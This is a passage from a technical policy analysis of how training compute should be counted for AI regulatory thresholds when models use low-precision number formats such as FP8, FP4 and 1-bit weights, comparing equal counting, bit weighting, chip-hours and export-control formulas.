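The last row is so high because 10 trillion tokens is already a lot of data for a model of this size, so the last few trillion add little under the formula. The results become absurd in the other direction. To catch up by using more tokens alone, the FP4 run would need about 110 times as many with the newer constants and about five times as many with the original ones.

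E, the loss that no amount of compute can remove, is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03, which is as large as the gap we are trying to convert. Moving E up or down by up to that amount, while keeping the predicted total loss the same, changes the middle estimate from 2.3 to anything between 2.1 and 2.7. E also depends on the text and how it is split into tokens, and Nvidia's mixture of curated and synthetic data is very different from DeepMind's.

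The formula is also being used far outside the range it was fitted to. The Chinchilla runs had at most 500 billion tokens, a twentieth of Nvidia's total. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the Chinchilla paper's advice on dividing compute between parameters and data, but that does not show that the formula is accurate for a run this long. In tests by *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a different formula, the Chinchilla formula's errors were about three to seven times larger for runs far outside the fitted range than for runs within it.

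### Checking the conversion against Nvidia's own runs

Nvidia's comparison of MXFP4 and NVFP4 can test the conversion from loss to compute. At 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, 36% more data closed a gap of about 1% of the loss. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants predict that this much extra data would close only 0.4%, and the original constants predict 0.6%. Additional compute therefore reduced loss about 1.5 to 2.3 times as effectively in Nvidia's setup as the formulas predict, so a given loss gap corresponded to proportionately less compute.

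If the formulas are wrong by the same proportion for the 12-billion-parameter model, the factor of 2.1–2.3 falls to about 1.5 or 1.6. This correction is rough because it relies on one comparison with rounded percentages and assumes that an error measured with extra data also applies to extra parameters. However, the corrected factor is the only one of these estimates that uses runs with Nvidia's own data and architecture.

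The small-model experiments provide another check. Putting Quartet's shares of 64% and 94% into Besiroglu and colleagues' formula gives a predicted gap of 1.3% at 12 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. This is surprisingly close to Nvidia's 1.5%, given that the format and recipe were different and the models behind Quartet's shares were 400 times smaller. Kumar and colleagues' shares would give a gap of more than 5%. Their law is still useful for thinking about precision, but its 4-bit constants greatly overstate the gap for current recipes.

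Nvidia also found that switching from NVFP4 to BF16 for the final phase of training narrowed the gap. If the FP4 model had learned only as much as a model trained with 43% of the compute, a short period of more precise arithmetic should not have helped much. Part of the gap may be due to rounding noise rather than missing knowledge, and the formula does not separate the two.

Better recipes reduce the factor further. For the 8-billion-parameter model, using Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the 2025 recipe's gap converts to a factor of about 1.9 and Mosaic's to 1.7, before any correction. The formula describes dense models, so it does not apply to the smaller gaps of the mixture of experts.

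### Loss or benchmarks?

The benchmark scores suggest that FP4 training reduced capability little or not at all, but the loss values suggest that an FP8 run with half the compute might have done as well. Anyone forecasting an FP4 model's capabilities has to decide which measure to rely on.

Loss is a far more precise measurement than benchmark scores. It differs by less than 0.07% between repeated runs, so a gap of 1.5% is more than 20 times the noise. In Agrusa and colleagues' repeated runs, MMLU-Pro scores varied by 6% for the larger model and 10% for the smaller, or almost three points in both cases. Programming scores varied by 6–7%, more than the 5% by which Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter NVFP4 model fell short of FP8. These benchmark figures may understate the noise, since they come from only three runs.

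It was also hard to tell from benchmarks which recipe was better. Mosaic had the lower loss on both models, but on the 8-billion-parameter model it scored 27.6 on MMLU-Pro, against 29.7 for the older recipe. Only two of the 12 results that Agrusa and colleagues report differed by more than the noise, and both favoured Mosaic, as its lower loss would suggest. Comparing benchmark scores from two single runs can therefore rule out a large drop in capability, but it can easily miss a drop of one or two points.

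The comparison between the FP4 and FP8 models can still be used to check the factor of 2.3, because a difference that large should have been visible. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter FP8 model used 15 times as much compute as the 8-billion-parameter model in Agrusa and colleagues' study, and scored 77.4 on MMLU instead of 61.0. That is about four points for each doubling of compute. Some of the improvement must have come from better data. But even if only half of it came from compute, a 2.3-fold reduction should have lowered the FP4 model's score by about two and a half points, and the score fell by only 0.8. Under the same assumption, a factor of 1.5 would lower the score by a little over one point, which fits the result better.

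Nvidia evaluated both models in BF16, so the benchmark scores measure how the FP4-trained model performs when it runs in higher precision. A developer who also serves the model in FP4 might get somewhat lower scores. None of these benchmarks tests the long, multi-step tasks that matter most for current models, where small errors can accumulate.

Forecasters should use loss to compare formats and recipes, but when they convert a loss gap into compute to judge how much it matters, they should check the result against benchmarks, preferably averaged over many tests and several runs. Current evidence suggests that FP8 operations contribute about as much to capability as BF16 operations if the scaling is fine-grained enough. For a well-executed FP4 run that keeps its sensitive layers in BF16, a reasonable estimate of capability-relevant compute is about two-thirds of a count that treats all formats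 equally, but anything from 40% to nearly 100% is possible. No public experiment has compared FP4 with a higher-precision format above 10²⁴ FLOP, so even this range is an extrapolation for the runs that the thresholds cover.

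## Should an operation count for less when it uses fewer bits?

Equal counting treats a 4-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, although the 4-bit operation takes much less chip time and may contribute less to the model. A precision-weighted count can correct for either difference, but one set of weights cannot correct for both. Weights based on bits approximate the chip time an operation takes, while weights based on experiments approximate how much it adds to capability. The two differ sharply at 8 bits, where an operation takes about half as much chip time as in BF16 but seems to add about as much capability.

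### Weighting by cost or by capability

Kumar and colleagues define the cost of a training run as

C = (6/16) × N × D × P,

where P is the number of bits in each input to a multiplication. At 16 bits this is the familiar 6ND, at 8 bits it is 3ND and at 4 bits 1.5ND. The formula assumes that cost falls in proportion to the number of bits, though the researchers note that overheads make the real savings smaller.

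They use C as a budget and measure capability separately, through the effective parameter count. If C tracked capability, every precision would perform equally well at a given C. But 7–8 bits performs best, so a bit-weighted count understates the capability of 8-bit runs relative to 16-bit ones. For example, an 8-bit model with twice as many parameters as a 16-bit model has the same C when both train on the same tokens. According to their full fit, the 8-bit model performs like a 16-bit model with about 1.7 times as many parameters as the original 16-bit model.

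A capability weight is the number of operations the same recipe would have needed in BF16 to reach the same capability, divided by the number the run used. Multiplying the equal count by this weight gives capability-relevant compute. The estimates in the previous section imply a weight of about 1 for FP8 with fine-grained scaling and about two-thirds for a good FP4 run that keeps its sensitive layers in BF16.

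Weighting operations by how much capability is lost at low precision would come closer to measuring what a regulator wants to know, but it would be much harder to administer. MXFP4 and NVFP4 are both 4-bit formats but lose different amounts of capability, so a table with one weight per number of bits would be wrong for some training recipes. To measure its own weight, a developer would have to train the model again in BF16 or extrapolate from small runs, which predict small gaps in loss poorly. The developer would also benefit from measuring a larger loss of capability, because that would lower its declared compute.

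### The weighted metric in US export controls

The United States already weights operations by bits, but it does so for chips. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the agency that runs US export controls. It defines a chip's "total processing performance", or TPP, as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-adds per second, in trillions, and the 2 counts each of them as two operations. The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication, so the wider running total does not affect the score. If a chip supports several formats, the exporter has to use the one with the highest TPP.

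Under the 2023 rule, a TPP of 4,800 put a data-centre chip in the strictest category of control. A chip reaches that level with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. Lower limits apply to chips with high performance for their area.

Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post on a hardware company's blog, gives its 16-bit peak as 989.5 trillion FLOP/s, or 494.75 trillion multiply-and-adds. The calculation is

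2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832.

In FP8 the chip is twice as fast and the bit length is half as great, so the result is the same.

The Bureau of Industry and Security specifies the dense peak for chips that support sparsity. In January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and Macau, and began to review applications case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau names the H200 as an example, but an exporter who used the doubled sparse peak would get a TPP of 31,664 for it, well over the limit.

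The highest-format rule matters for newer chips. A GB200 has a TPP of about 40,000 whether it is calculated in BF16, FP8 or FP4. A GB300 also has about 40,000 in BF16 and FP8, but its FP4 peak is six times its BF16 peak, so the rule sets its TPP at about 60,000.

### Why the weight suits chips better than models

An export official has to judge a chip before anyone knows what its buyer will run on it. Weighting by bits gives the official a single score to compare with a limit, and using the chip's highest score across precisions accounts for whichever precision scores best. The inputs are also easy to check, because manufacturers publish peak speeds and, under the 2026 rule, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample from each shipment.

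A compute declaration is meant to predict what a model can do, so it is more useful to know what the model learned from the arithmetic than what resources the arithmetic used. The developer has already chosen the number formats for the declared run, and an outsider cannot look up the mix on a datasheet because it is part of the training recipe.

Until 2006, the United States rated computers for export control with a formula that counted short operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that this overstated computers' scientific capability by up to a factor of two. Ordinary processors had gained fast short operations for multimedia, which were of little use for the simulations that worried the government. The replacement formula therefore counted only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Short formats are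 the useful ones for training AI models, so the same operation can deserve a weight near zero for simulation and near one for training.

Bit width is only an approximate measure even of chip time. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Blackwell chips process 6-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit numbers. Relative to a 16-bit operation, a 6-bit operation would have a weight of 0.375 by bits but 0.5 by chip time. On a GB300, an FP4 operation has a weight of 0.25 by bits and 0.17 by chip time.

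### NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run, counted three ways

NVIDIA trained its 12-billion-parameter test model on 10 trillion tokens, which is 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP under equal counting. It kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16. If the other 84% of all operations were in FP4, the bit-weighted count is

7.2 × 10²³ × (0.84 × 4/16 + 0.16) ≈ 2.7 × 10²³.

For comparison, NVIDIA trained an FP8 model with the same architecture and data, and it had the same average benchmark score. If all its operations were in FP8, its bit-weighted count is 3.6 × 10²³.

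| Run | Equal counting | Weighted by bits | Weighted by capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, with 16% in BF16 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²³ | about 4.8 × 10²³ (2.9 to 7.2) |
| FP8 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²³ | about 7.2 × 10²³ |
| BF16 (hypothetical) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |

Bit weighting matches the capability estimate surprisingly well for the two models that NVIDIA trained. The FP4 run is a quarter below the FP8 run with bit weighting and a third below it in the capability estimate. Bit weighting is inaccurate when comparing FP8 with BF16, because it halves the count for FP8 even though experiments have found almost no loss of capability.

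This calculation is approximate, because a share of layers is not the same as a share of operations and NVIDIA also kept attention and the output step in higher precision. If only 70% of the operations were in FP4, the bit-weighted count would be 3.4 × 10²³, almost the same as for the FP8 run. That run probably had some operations in higher precision too. If 16% of its operations were in BF16, its count would be 4.2 × 10²³.

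The count also depends on which bits we include. NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per value if we include the block scale factors, which raises the FP4 run's count to 2.9 × 10²³. Including the additions changes the count much more. The chip adds up the products in 32 bits whatever the format of the inputs, so a multiply-and-add in FP4 involves a 4-bit and a 32-bit operation, compared with a 16-bit and a 32-bit one in BF16. Averaging over both operations would give FP4 a weight of 0.75 and the run a count of 5.7 × 10²³, more than twice the original figure. A law that weighted operations by bits would need a definition as specific as the one for TPP.

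None of these choices would change the model's status under the AI Act, because every figure is between the EU's two thresholds. The choice would matter for a run 20 times as large. Equal counting would give 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold, while bit weighting would give 5.3 × 10²⁴, well below it.

### The case for equal counting

Counting every operation equally is simple because an engineer can calculate the total from the number of active parameters and tokens, without working out which layers used which format or deciding whether to count the bits in scale factors.

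Lowering precision has so far caused only small measured losses in model performance, which also supports counting operations equally, at least down to 8 bits. Erben and colleagues add that, with the same number of operations, a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained in FP16. Weighting by bits would correct a very small error by introducing a twofold one each time precision is halved. Under such weighting, a developer with a BF16 run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could get below the EU's threshold just by switching to FP8, which it would probably want to do anyway to save money.

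This argument is weaker at 4 bits, where an operation's weight could be as low as 0.4 even with a careful training recipe. Still, precision is a fairly small source of error compared with architecture. A mixture-of-experts model reached the same loss as a dense model with about a seventh of the operations, and nobody proposes multiplying its count by seven to compensate.

Equal counting also lets developers avoid disclosing their formats if the count comes from the architecture. If it comes from hardware logs, an auditor needs the format to convert chip time into operations for an equal count, but may not need it for a bit-weighted count. In the earlier example of 20,000 GB200 chips running at 30% of their peak, the equal count is four times as high in FP4 as in BF16, while the bit-weighted count, with BF16 as the unit, is 7.8 × 10²⁵ in both cases.

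This is probably the best argument for weighting by bits when rival governments do not trust each other's paperwork, but it depends on the chip. On GB300s the same utilization would give 7.8 × 10²⁵ in BF16 and 1.2 × 10²⁶ in FP4, because FP4 is faster there than its bit length implies. A limit that is easy to verify may also fail to limit the right thing, because a state that moved from BF16 to FP8 could perform twice as many operations within the same allowance, with little loss of capability per operation.

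### The case for weighting

Weighting operations by bits makes more sense if a threshold is meant to identify developers with large resources. Erben and colleagues list identifying such developers among the advantages of compute thresholds, since compute tracks spending. Counting all operations equally weakens that link, because operations in smaller formats can take less chip time. On GB200 chips, 10²⁵ operations take about 2.8 million chip-hours in BF16 at 40% utilization, but only 1.1 million in FP4 at 25%. As formats get smaller, the same threshold therefore applies to developers with smaller budgets.

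Weighting operations by bits would only partly restore the link between operation counts and cost, because better chips and lower hardware prices also make operations cheaper. A law could use cost directly, as New York's legislature did when it included a $100 million test in the first version of the RAISE Act.

Very low bit widths are a more serious problem for equal counting. A single logic gate can multiply two 1-bit numbers, yet this operation counts as much as a BF16 multiplication. If a future chip performed such operations very quickly, a developer could exceed a threshold with a cheap run and a mediocre model. Weighting operations by bit width would make the rule less sensitive to future formats.

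The weight is hard to choose in advance. If a legislature had based it on the 19% effective share in Kumar and colleagues' 2024 fit, it would have been undercounting 4-bit models by a factor of more than three a year later, when QuEST reached 70%. A weight based on bits avoids this problem only because it isn't meant to measure capability.

For a declaration about a model, counting all operations equally is therefore the better default for the formats that developers use now. A regulator could also ask for the number of operations in each format. That would reveal part of the training recipe, but it would let the regulator weight the formats differently later if experiments justified it.

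### Does a 1-bit model need only 0.16ND?

Weighting operations by energy use can give a figure far from the number of operations performed. Erben and colleagues propose dividing the six in 6ND by BitNet's energy advantage, which gives 0.16ND. For a model with 30 billion parameters, *BitNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the standard 16-bit version uses 5.21 joules for multiplications and 2.45 for additions, while BitNet, with its 1-bit weights, uses 0.20 joules in total.

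These figures are for inference. Wang and colleagues' table is for an input of 512 tokens, and a quick calculation confirms that it covers one forward pass. Multiplying 30 billion weights by 512 tokens and by 0.34 picojoules, the energy of one 16-bit multiplication, gives 5.2 joules. Erben and colleagues call the result a formula for inference compute in a footnote, but they apply it to training in their main text. The forward pass accounts for only 2ND of the 6ND operations in training.

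BitNet's backward pass does not use 1-bit arithmetic throughout. Wang and colleagues keep the gradients and the optimizer's data in high precision. They also keep a master copy of every weight in high precision, as FP8 and FP4 recipes do. Kumar and colleagues point out that rounding only the weights saves no compute in training, because current chips need both inputs to a multiplication in the same format and so still multiply in high precision.

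BitNet also rounds its activations to 8 bits, so a chip could run the forward pass as 8-bit integer arithmetic. Even then, a bit-weighted count would be about 5ND (1ND for the forward pass and 4ND for a 16-bit backward pass), which is 30 times the proposed figure.

The coefficient also depends on things that have no effect on the training run. Using the same table and method:

| Comparison in Wang and colleagues' table | Energy ratio | Resulting formula |
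|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion parameters, 16-bit baseline, 7 nm chip | 28 | 0.21ND |
| 30 billion parameters, 16-bit baseline, 7 nm chip | 38 | 0.16ND |
| 30 billion parameters, 16-bit baseline, 45 nm chip | 32 | 0.19ND |
| 30 billion parameters, 32-bit baseline, 7 nm chip | 130 | 0.05ND |

*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), which describes a later version of BitNet, reports a 71.4-fold energy saving for matrix multiplication. A weight based on that saving would reduce the formula to 0.08ND. Energy weights would also change the count for ordinary formats. An 8-bit integer multiply-and-add uses about 15% as much energy as a 16-bit floating-point one, according to Wang and colleagues' figures, so its weight would be 0.15 instead of the 0.5 that its bit length implies.

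The proposal is no better as a measure of capability. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, describe a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens. Each weight is −1, 0 or +1, which takes about 1.58 bits of information. They compared it with conventional models of similar size on 16 benchmarks:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | 6ND | Average score |
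|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 2 billion | 4 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 55.2 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 11 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 48.7 |
| MiniCPM | 2 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1.3 × 10²² | 42.1 |

Counted as 0.16ND, BitNet's training compute would be 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of Qwen2.5's, for almost the same score. It would also be a tenth of MiniCPM's, although BitNet scored 12 points higher. The models differ in their data and later training, so the table cannot show how much 1-bit weights reduce capability. But those differences would have to be implausibly large for 0.16ND to predict capability well. Counting all 6ND operations gives a much more sensible comparison.

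### When multiplications become additions

Wang and colleagues argue that the usual FLOP count does not apply to 1-bit models because integer arithmetic accounts for most of the resources they use. That is a good reason to measure the resources needed to run them in another way, but additions are still operations. Suppose a layer has the weights 1, −1 and 0 and the inputs 5, 3 and 7. An ordinary chip performs three multiply-and-adds, which count as six operations. A specialised circuit could ignore the 7 and calculate 5 − 3 with one subtraction.

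Such a circuit could avoid multiplications only in the forward pass and in the half of the backward pass that multiplies errors by weights. The other half multiplies errors by activations to work out how each weight should change, and neither of those inputs is limited to −1, 0 and 1. If we ignore the savings from zeros, the count falls from 6ND to 4ND. This design cannot reach the earlier lower bound of 3ND, which assumed that every multiplication disappeared.

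A regulator could count either the operations the model's mathematics requires on paper or those the circuit performs. Under the second rule, two developers who trained identical models on different chips would declare different totals. The first rule keeps the count independent of the hardware but includes multiplications that never took place. The second rule's count of 4ND is a third less than the first rule's 6ND, a difference slightly larger than the European Commission's 30% margin. Regulators would have to choose between the two counts if specialised training chips became common, but the difference is small compared with the gap between 6ND and 0.16ND.

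### When several small products replace a large one

Software can also increase the count by building one high-precision multiplication out of several low-precision ones. To multiply 47 by 36 by hand using only single digits, we calculate 4 × 3, 4 × 6, 7 × 3 and 7 × 6, shift the results into the right columns and add them up to get 1,692. In the same way, a chip can multiply two 16-bit integers by splitting each into two 8-bit halves and calculating four 8-bit products.

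| Way of counting | Multiplications counted for one emulated 16-bit product |
|---|---|
| From the model's mathematics | 1 |
| Every executed multiplication | 4 |
| Executed multiplications, weighted by bits | 2 |

Bit weighting removes only part of the excess. Splitting both numbers in a multiplication into k pieces produces k² products, each with a weight of 1/k, so the total is still k times too high. Weighting by the square of the number of bits would correct this, but it would count an ordinary FP8 operation as a quarter of a BF16 one, which is even further from the experimental results.

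The Frontier Model Forum does not discuss emulation, but its reason for excluding recomputation also applies here. The extra products replace one multiplication that the chip could have performed in a wider format, and they do not make the model more capable. A count based on the model's architecture automatically excludes them. On-chip counters include them, so an auditor who relied on counters would overstate the run's compute.

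However, an exemption for emulation would create a loophole. A developer could describe ordinary 8-bit operations as parts of emulated 16-bit ones and divide its count by four. To check such a claim, an auditor would need to inspect the software or compare the count with the model's size and number of training tokens.

Emulation makes little sense for large training runs on current chips. Splitting each number in two turns one product into four, so emulation saves time only if the smaller format is more than four times as fast. On a GB300, FP4 is three times as fast as FP8, so emulating an FP8 product in FP4 would take at least a third longer than using FP8 directly. That could change if chip designers keep adding 4-bit circuits faster than 8-bit ones.

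## Which convention best tracks capability, and how does each drift from it?

No published study seems to have directly compared equal counts, bit-weighted counts, hardware-logged counts and chip-hours as predictors of what a model can do. The available evidence, from experiments with other aims, favours equal counting for runs in BF16 and FP8. For FP4, the loss of capability per operation is so uncertain that no convention is clearly best.

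### The closest existing comparisons

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) comes closest in method. Force-field models predict the forces between atoms, and some of their architectures use chips much less efficiently than others. The researchers therefore fitted the loss twice, once against theoretical FLOPs and once against training hours on identical hardware. But they compared architectures rather than numeric formats, and their models have little in common with language models.

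*Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is a better source on formats. The researchers trained small language models on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer chip. They trained models of five sizes in both BF16 and FP8, each on 20 tokens per parameter. The FP8 models' loss was 0.0031 to 0.0039 higher. According to the researchers' fitted curve, a BF16 run could have matched the FP8 loss with 98% of the compute. FP8 made training 1.36 times as fast at 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of the operations in their main recipe ran in FP8.

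These figures are enough for a rough comparison of the conventions. If the BF16 run scores 1 on every measure, the FP8 run scores as follows:

| Measure of the FP8 run | Value | Error as a measure of capability |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 compute needed for the same loss | 0.98 | none, by definition |
| Equal count | 1.00 | 2% too high |
| Chip-hours on the same chip | 0.74 | 25% too low |
| Bit-weighted count | 0.64 | 35% too low |

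Equal counting tracks capability best here, by a wide margin. But the models were small and trained on only 20 tokens per parameter, which is very few by current standards and far below the roughly 700 used for the team's final model.

The same exercise is much less conclusive for FP4. Earlier evidence suggested that an operation in a good FP4 run is worth about two-thirds of a BF16 operation, within a range from 40% to nearly 100%. If 84% of the operations are in FP4, bit weighting values the average operation in the run at 0.37 of a BF16 operation. Counting chip-hours values it at 0.63 or 0.50, based on measured speedups of 1.59 and 2.01 over BF16. If two-thirds is right, equal counting is 50% too high, bit weighting is about 45% too low, and chip-hours are 6–25% too low.

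Chip-hours come closest, but only by coincidence, because slow software cancels much of FP4's speed advantage. Faster software would reduce the chip-hours without changing the model. Of the other two conventions, bit weighting would be proportionally closer than equal counting if the true value lies in the part of the range below about 0.6.

All of this measures capability by loss, which may make FP4 look more capable than it is. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small models on invented biographies, in which each person appeared between 1 and 256 times, and counted how many appearances a model needed to recall a person's birth date, university or employer. At about 40 million parameters, the NVFP4 model needed 1.32 times as many appearances as the BF16 model, although its loss was only about 0.5% higher. With the biographies mixed into ordinary web text, the NVFP4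 model needed 1.52 times as many, and its loss was about 2% higher.

Some of this disadvantage remained when Lu and Zhang compared the models at equal loss instead of equal training. The NVFP4 model still needed about 1.2 times as many appearances. Average loss gives little weight to rare facts because most of the text a model predicts is about common ones, so better recipes may look more successful by loss than they are. Lu and Zhang's version of Nvidia's recipe closed 60% of the loss gap on the biographies but only 42% of the gap in appearances.

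If a developer had to make the whole run 1.32 to 1.52 times as long to compensate for this, an FP4 operation would be worth 66–76% of a BF16 one. That range is close to the two-thirds estimated from loss, but it comes from tiny models with emulated arithmetic, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

A single weight for each format may also be wrong, because the right weight could depend on the size of the run. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) analyses a simplified model mathematically and counts each operation's compute according to its precision. Rounding only the forward pass can leave the rate at which error falls with compute unchanged, so the damage is a constant factor. Rounding elsewhere can change the rate itself. An FP4 operation would then be worth a different fraction of a BF16 operation in a small run than in a large one.

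### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would extend Luo and colleagues' comparison to more formats and longer runs. Researchers would train models of several sizes in BF16, FP8, NVFP4 and MXFP4, with the same architecture and data. They would record each run's chip-hours and number of operations in each format, ideally on two generations of chip. They would then fit a curve of loss against compute to the BF16 runs alone and use it to predict the loss of the other runs.

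Each convention would give a different compute figure for the same FP8 or FP4 run, and so a different prediction. Suppose an FP8 run like Luo and colleagues' used 10²² FLOP. The curve would predict the loss of a BF16 run with 10²² FLOP under equal counting, or 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP under bit weighting. The convention with the smallest errors across all the runs would be the best predictor. Researchers could repeat the comparison using benchmark averages and the recall of rare facts instead of loss.

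The runs would have to be long, because short runs predicted the ranking of FP4 recipes poorly in tests by Agrusa and colleagues. Researchers would also need to repeat some runs, because the FP8 gap of 0.003 to 0.004 is only two or three times the difference that random variation can produce between identical runs.

Already released models could provide a cheaper test, though probably not a good one, because models trained with equal compute differ greatly in performance. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected benchmark scores and 6ND counts for 809 language models. One could add each model's numerical format and check which count best fits the scores. But even after an adjustment for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

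With that much variation, and assuming efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a study would need about 70 models in each format for an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference per operation, and about 200 to detect a 1.5-fold one. Far fewer models are known to have been trained in FP4. Format also correlates with newer chips, later release dates and mixture-of-experts designs, so even a large study might attribute a difference to the wrong cause.

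### One run in three formats

The choice of convention can decide whether the law applies to a model. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The analytic count is

6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is 20% above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The table shows the same run on GB200 chips. The utilization figures are assumptions, chosen to reflect the fact that utilization usually falls when the format gets faster.

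| Format | Utilization | GB200-hours | Analytic count | Bit-weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 40% | 3.3 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| FP8 | 30% | 2.2 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| FP4 | 25% | 1.3 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

Only the bit-weighted counts for FP8 and FP4 are below the 10²⁵ threshold. Both are calculated as if every operation used the format in the first column, which no real run does. With 72% of operations in FP8, as in Luo and colleagues' recipe, the FP8 count would rise to 7.7 × 10²⁴. With 84% in FP4, the FP4 count would rise to 4.4 × 10²⁴, so both would still be below the threshold.

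Bit weighting misclassifies the FP8 run. The model would be almost exactly as capable as the BF16 version, which the law covers, yet its developer would escape the obligations. It is unclear whether the FP4 run should fall above or below the threshold. At two-thirds of the analytic count, its capability-relevant compute would be 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the threshold. If an FP4 operation is worth more than 83% of a BF16 one, the model belongs above the threshold.

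Equal counting might therefore include an FP4 model somewhat weaker than those the threshold is meant to catch. If the threshold only selects models for closer examination, this mistake creates some extra work for the developer and the regulator, which is less serious than missing a capable model and defeating the purpose of the rule. Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy staff, suggests that compute metrics could be used for this kind of selection instead of for predicting capability precisely.

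### How each convention drifts

A limit that fits today's models becomes looser or tighter as chips, formats and training methods change.

Chip-hours drift fastest with hardware. The number of operations in one chip-hour at peak throughput has risen by a factor of more than 100 since the A100:

| Chip and format | Operations in one chip-hour at peak |
|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| H100, BF16 | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |
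| H100, FP8 | 7.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| GB200, BF16 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| GB200, FP4 | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| GB300, FP4 | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rubin, FP4 for training | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

Peak throughput per chip rises 32-fold from the A100 in BF16 to the GB200 in FP4. Faster 16-bit arithmetic accounts for a factor of eight and the smaller format for a factor of four. A law that limited chip-hours without naming a chip would allow much larger runs with each generation, even if every developer stayed with BF16.

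In practice, developers gain less from a new format than the peak speeds suggest. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports that FP8 cut training time by only 7–22%, with accuracy on par with BF16. *LLMQ* (2025), which describes training software for consumer chips, reports speedups of about 50% for large enough models. So switching to FP8 lets a developer do something like 10–50% more training within the same chip-hour limit at first, and more as the software improves.

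Analytic counts do not change with the hardware, but they don't measure how much each operation adds to capability. A model trained in FP4 can be less capable than its count suggests. More often, the count understates a newer model's capability, because developers find ways to get more from each operation. The article by staff at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind gives the example of reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. The article estimates that the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though it isn't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and o1 also uses more compute on each answer.

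A FLOP total that combines pretraining and reasoning training counts their operations equally, although their effects on capability are very different. No weighting by precision would correct for this, because both may run in the same format.

Errors in the inputs to a hardware-logged count carry through to the result. An auditor who learned that the hypothetical FP4 run took 1.33 million GB200-hours might assume 40% utilization. The result would be 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the FP4 peak, or 4.8 × 10²⁴ using the BF16 peak. The true figure is 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the first estimate is 60% too high and the second is 60% too low. The error from picking the wrong peak grows with each generation, because the speed gap between the fastest format and BF16 widens. A smaller error arises if the log includes hours when the chips were waiting for repairs.

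Bit-weighted counts understate low-precision runs, and the understatement grows as training methods improve, because the weight of an FP4 operation stays at 0.25.

Developers also respond to the rules. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that loose guidelines give developers a strong incentive for "creative compliance", or following the wording of a rule while avoiding its purpose. If a convention counts one kind of work for less, developers have a reason to do more of it or to describe other work as that kind. Equal counting has the advantage of not giving them this reason to choose one number format over another, because it counts an operation the same in every format.

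Casper and colleagues go further and want developers to count all the computation behind a model, including recomputation and multiplications by zero that the hardware performs. They consider the Frontier Model Forum's exclusions a loophole. Counting everything would make the total harder to manipulate but a worse guide to capability, because recomputation does not improve the model. That error may be worth accepting for a threshold that only triggers an examination, but not for comparing two models.

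They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the rules alone. The two measures drift in different directions. As arithmetic gets cheaper, a developer can do a larger run without exceeding a cost limit, but a FLOP limit still applies to that run whatever it costs.

### When does a twofold error matter?

Counting errors can put a run that is close to a threshold on the wrong side of it, but they seem to affect capability less than the other factors that make models with the same compute differ.

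| Source of error or variation | Typical factor |
|---|---|
| FP8 instead of BF16, for the same operations | 1.02 |
| Analytic and hardware-based estimates of the same run | 1.4 |
| Good FP4 training instead of BF16 | 1.5, possibly 1 to 2.5 |
| Bit weighting of an FP8 run | 1.5 to 2 |
| Mixture of experts instead of a dense model | about 7 |
| Efficient and inefficient models, same developer and period | 41 |

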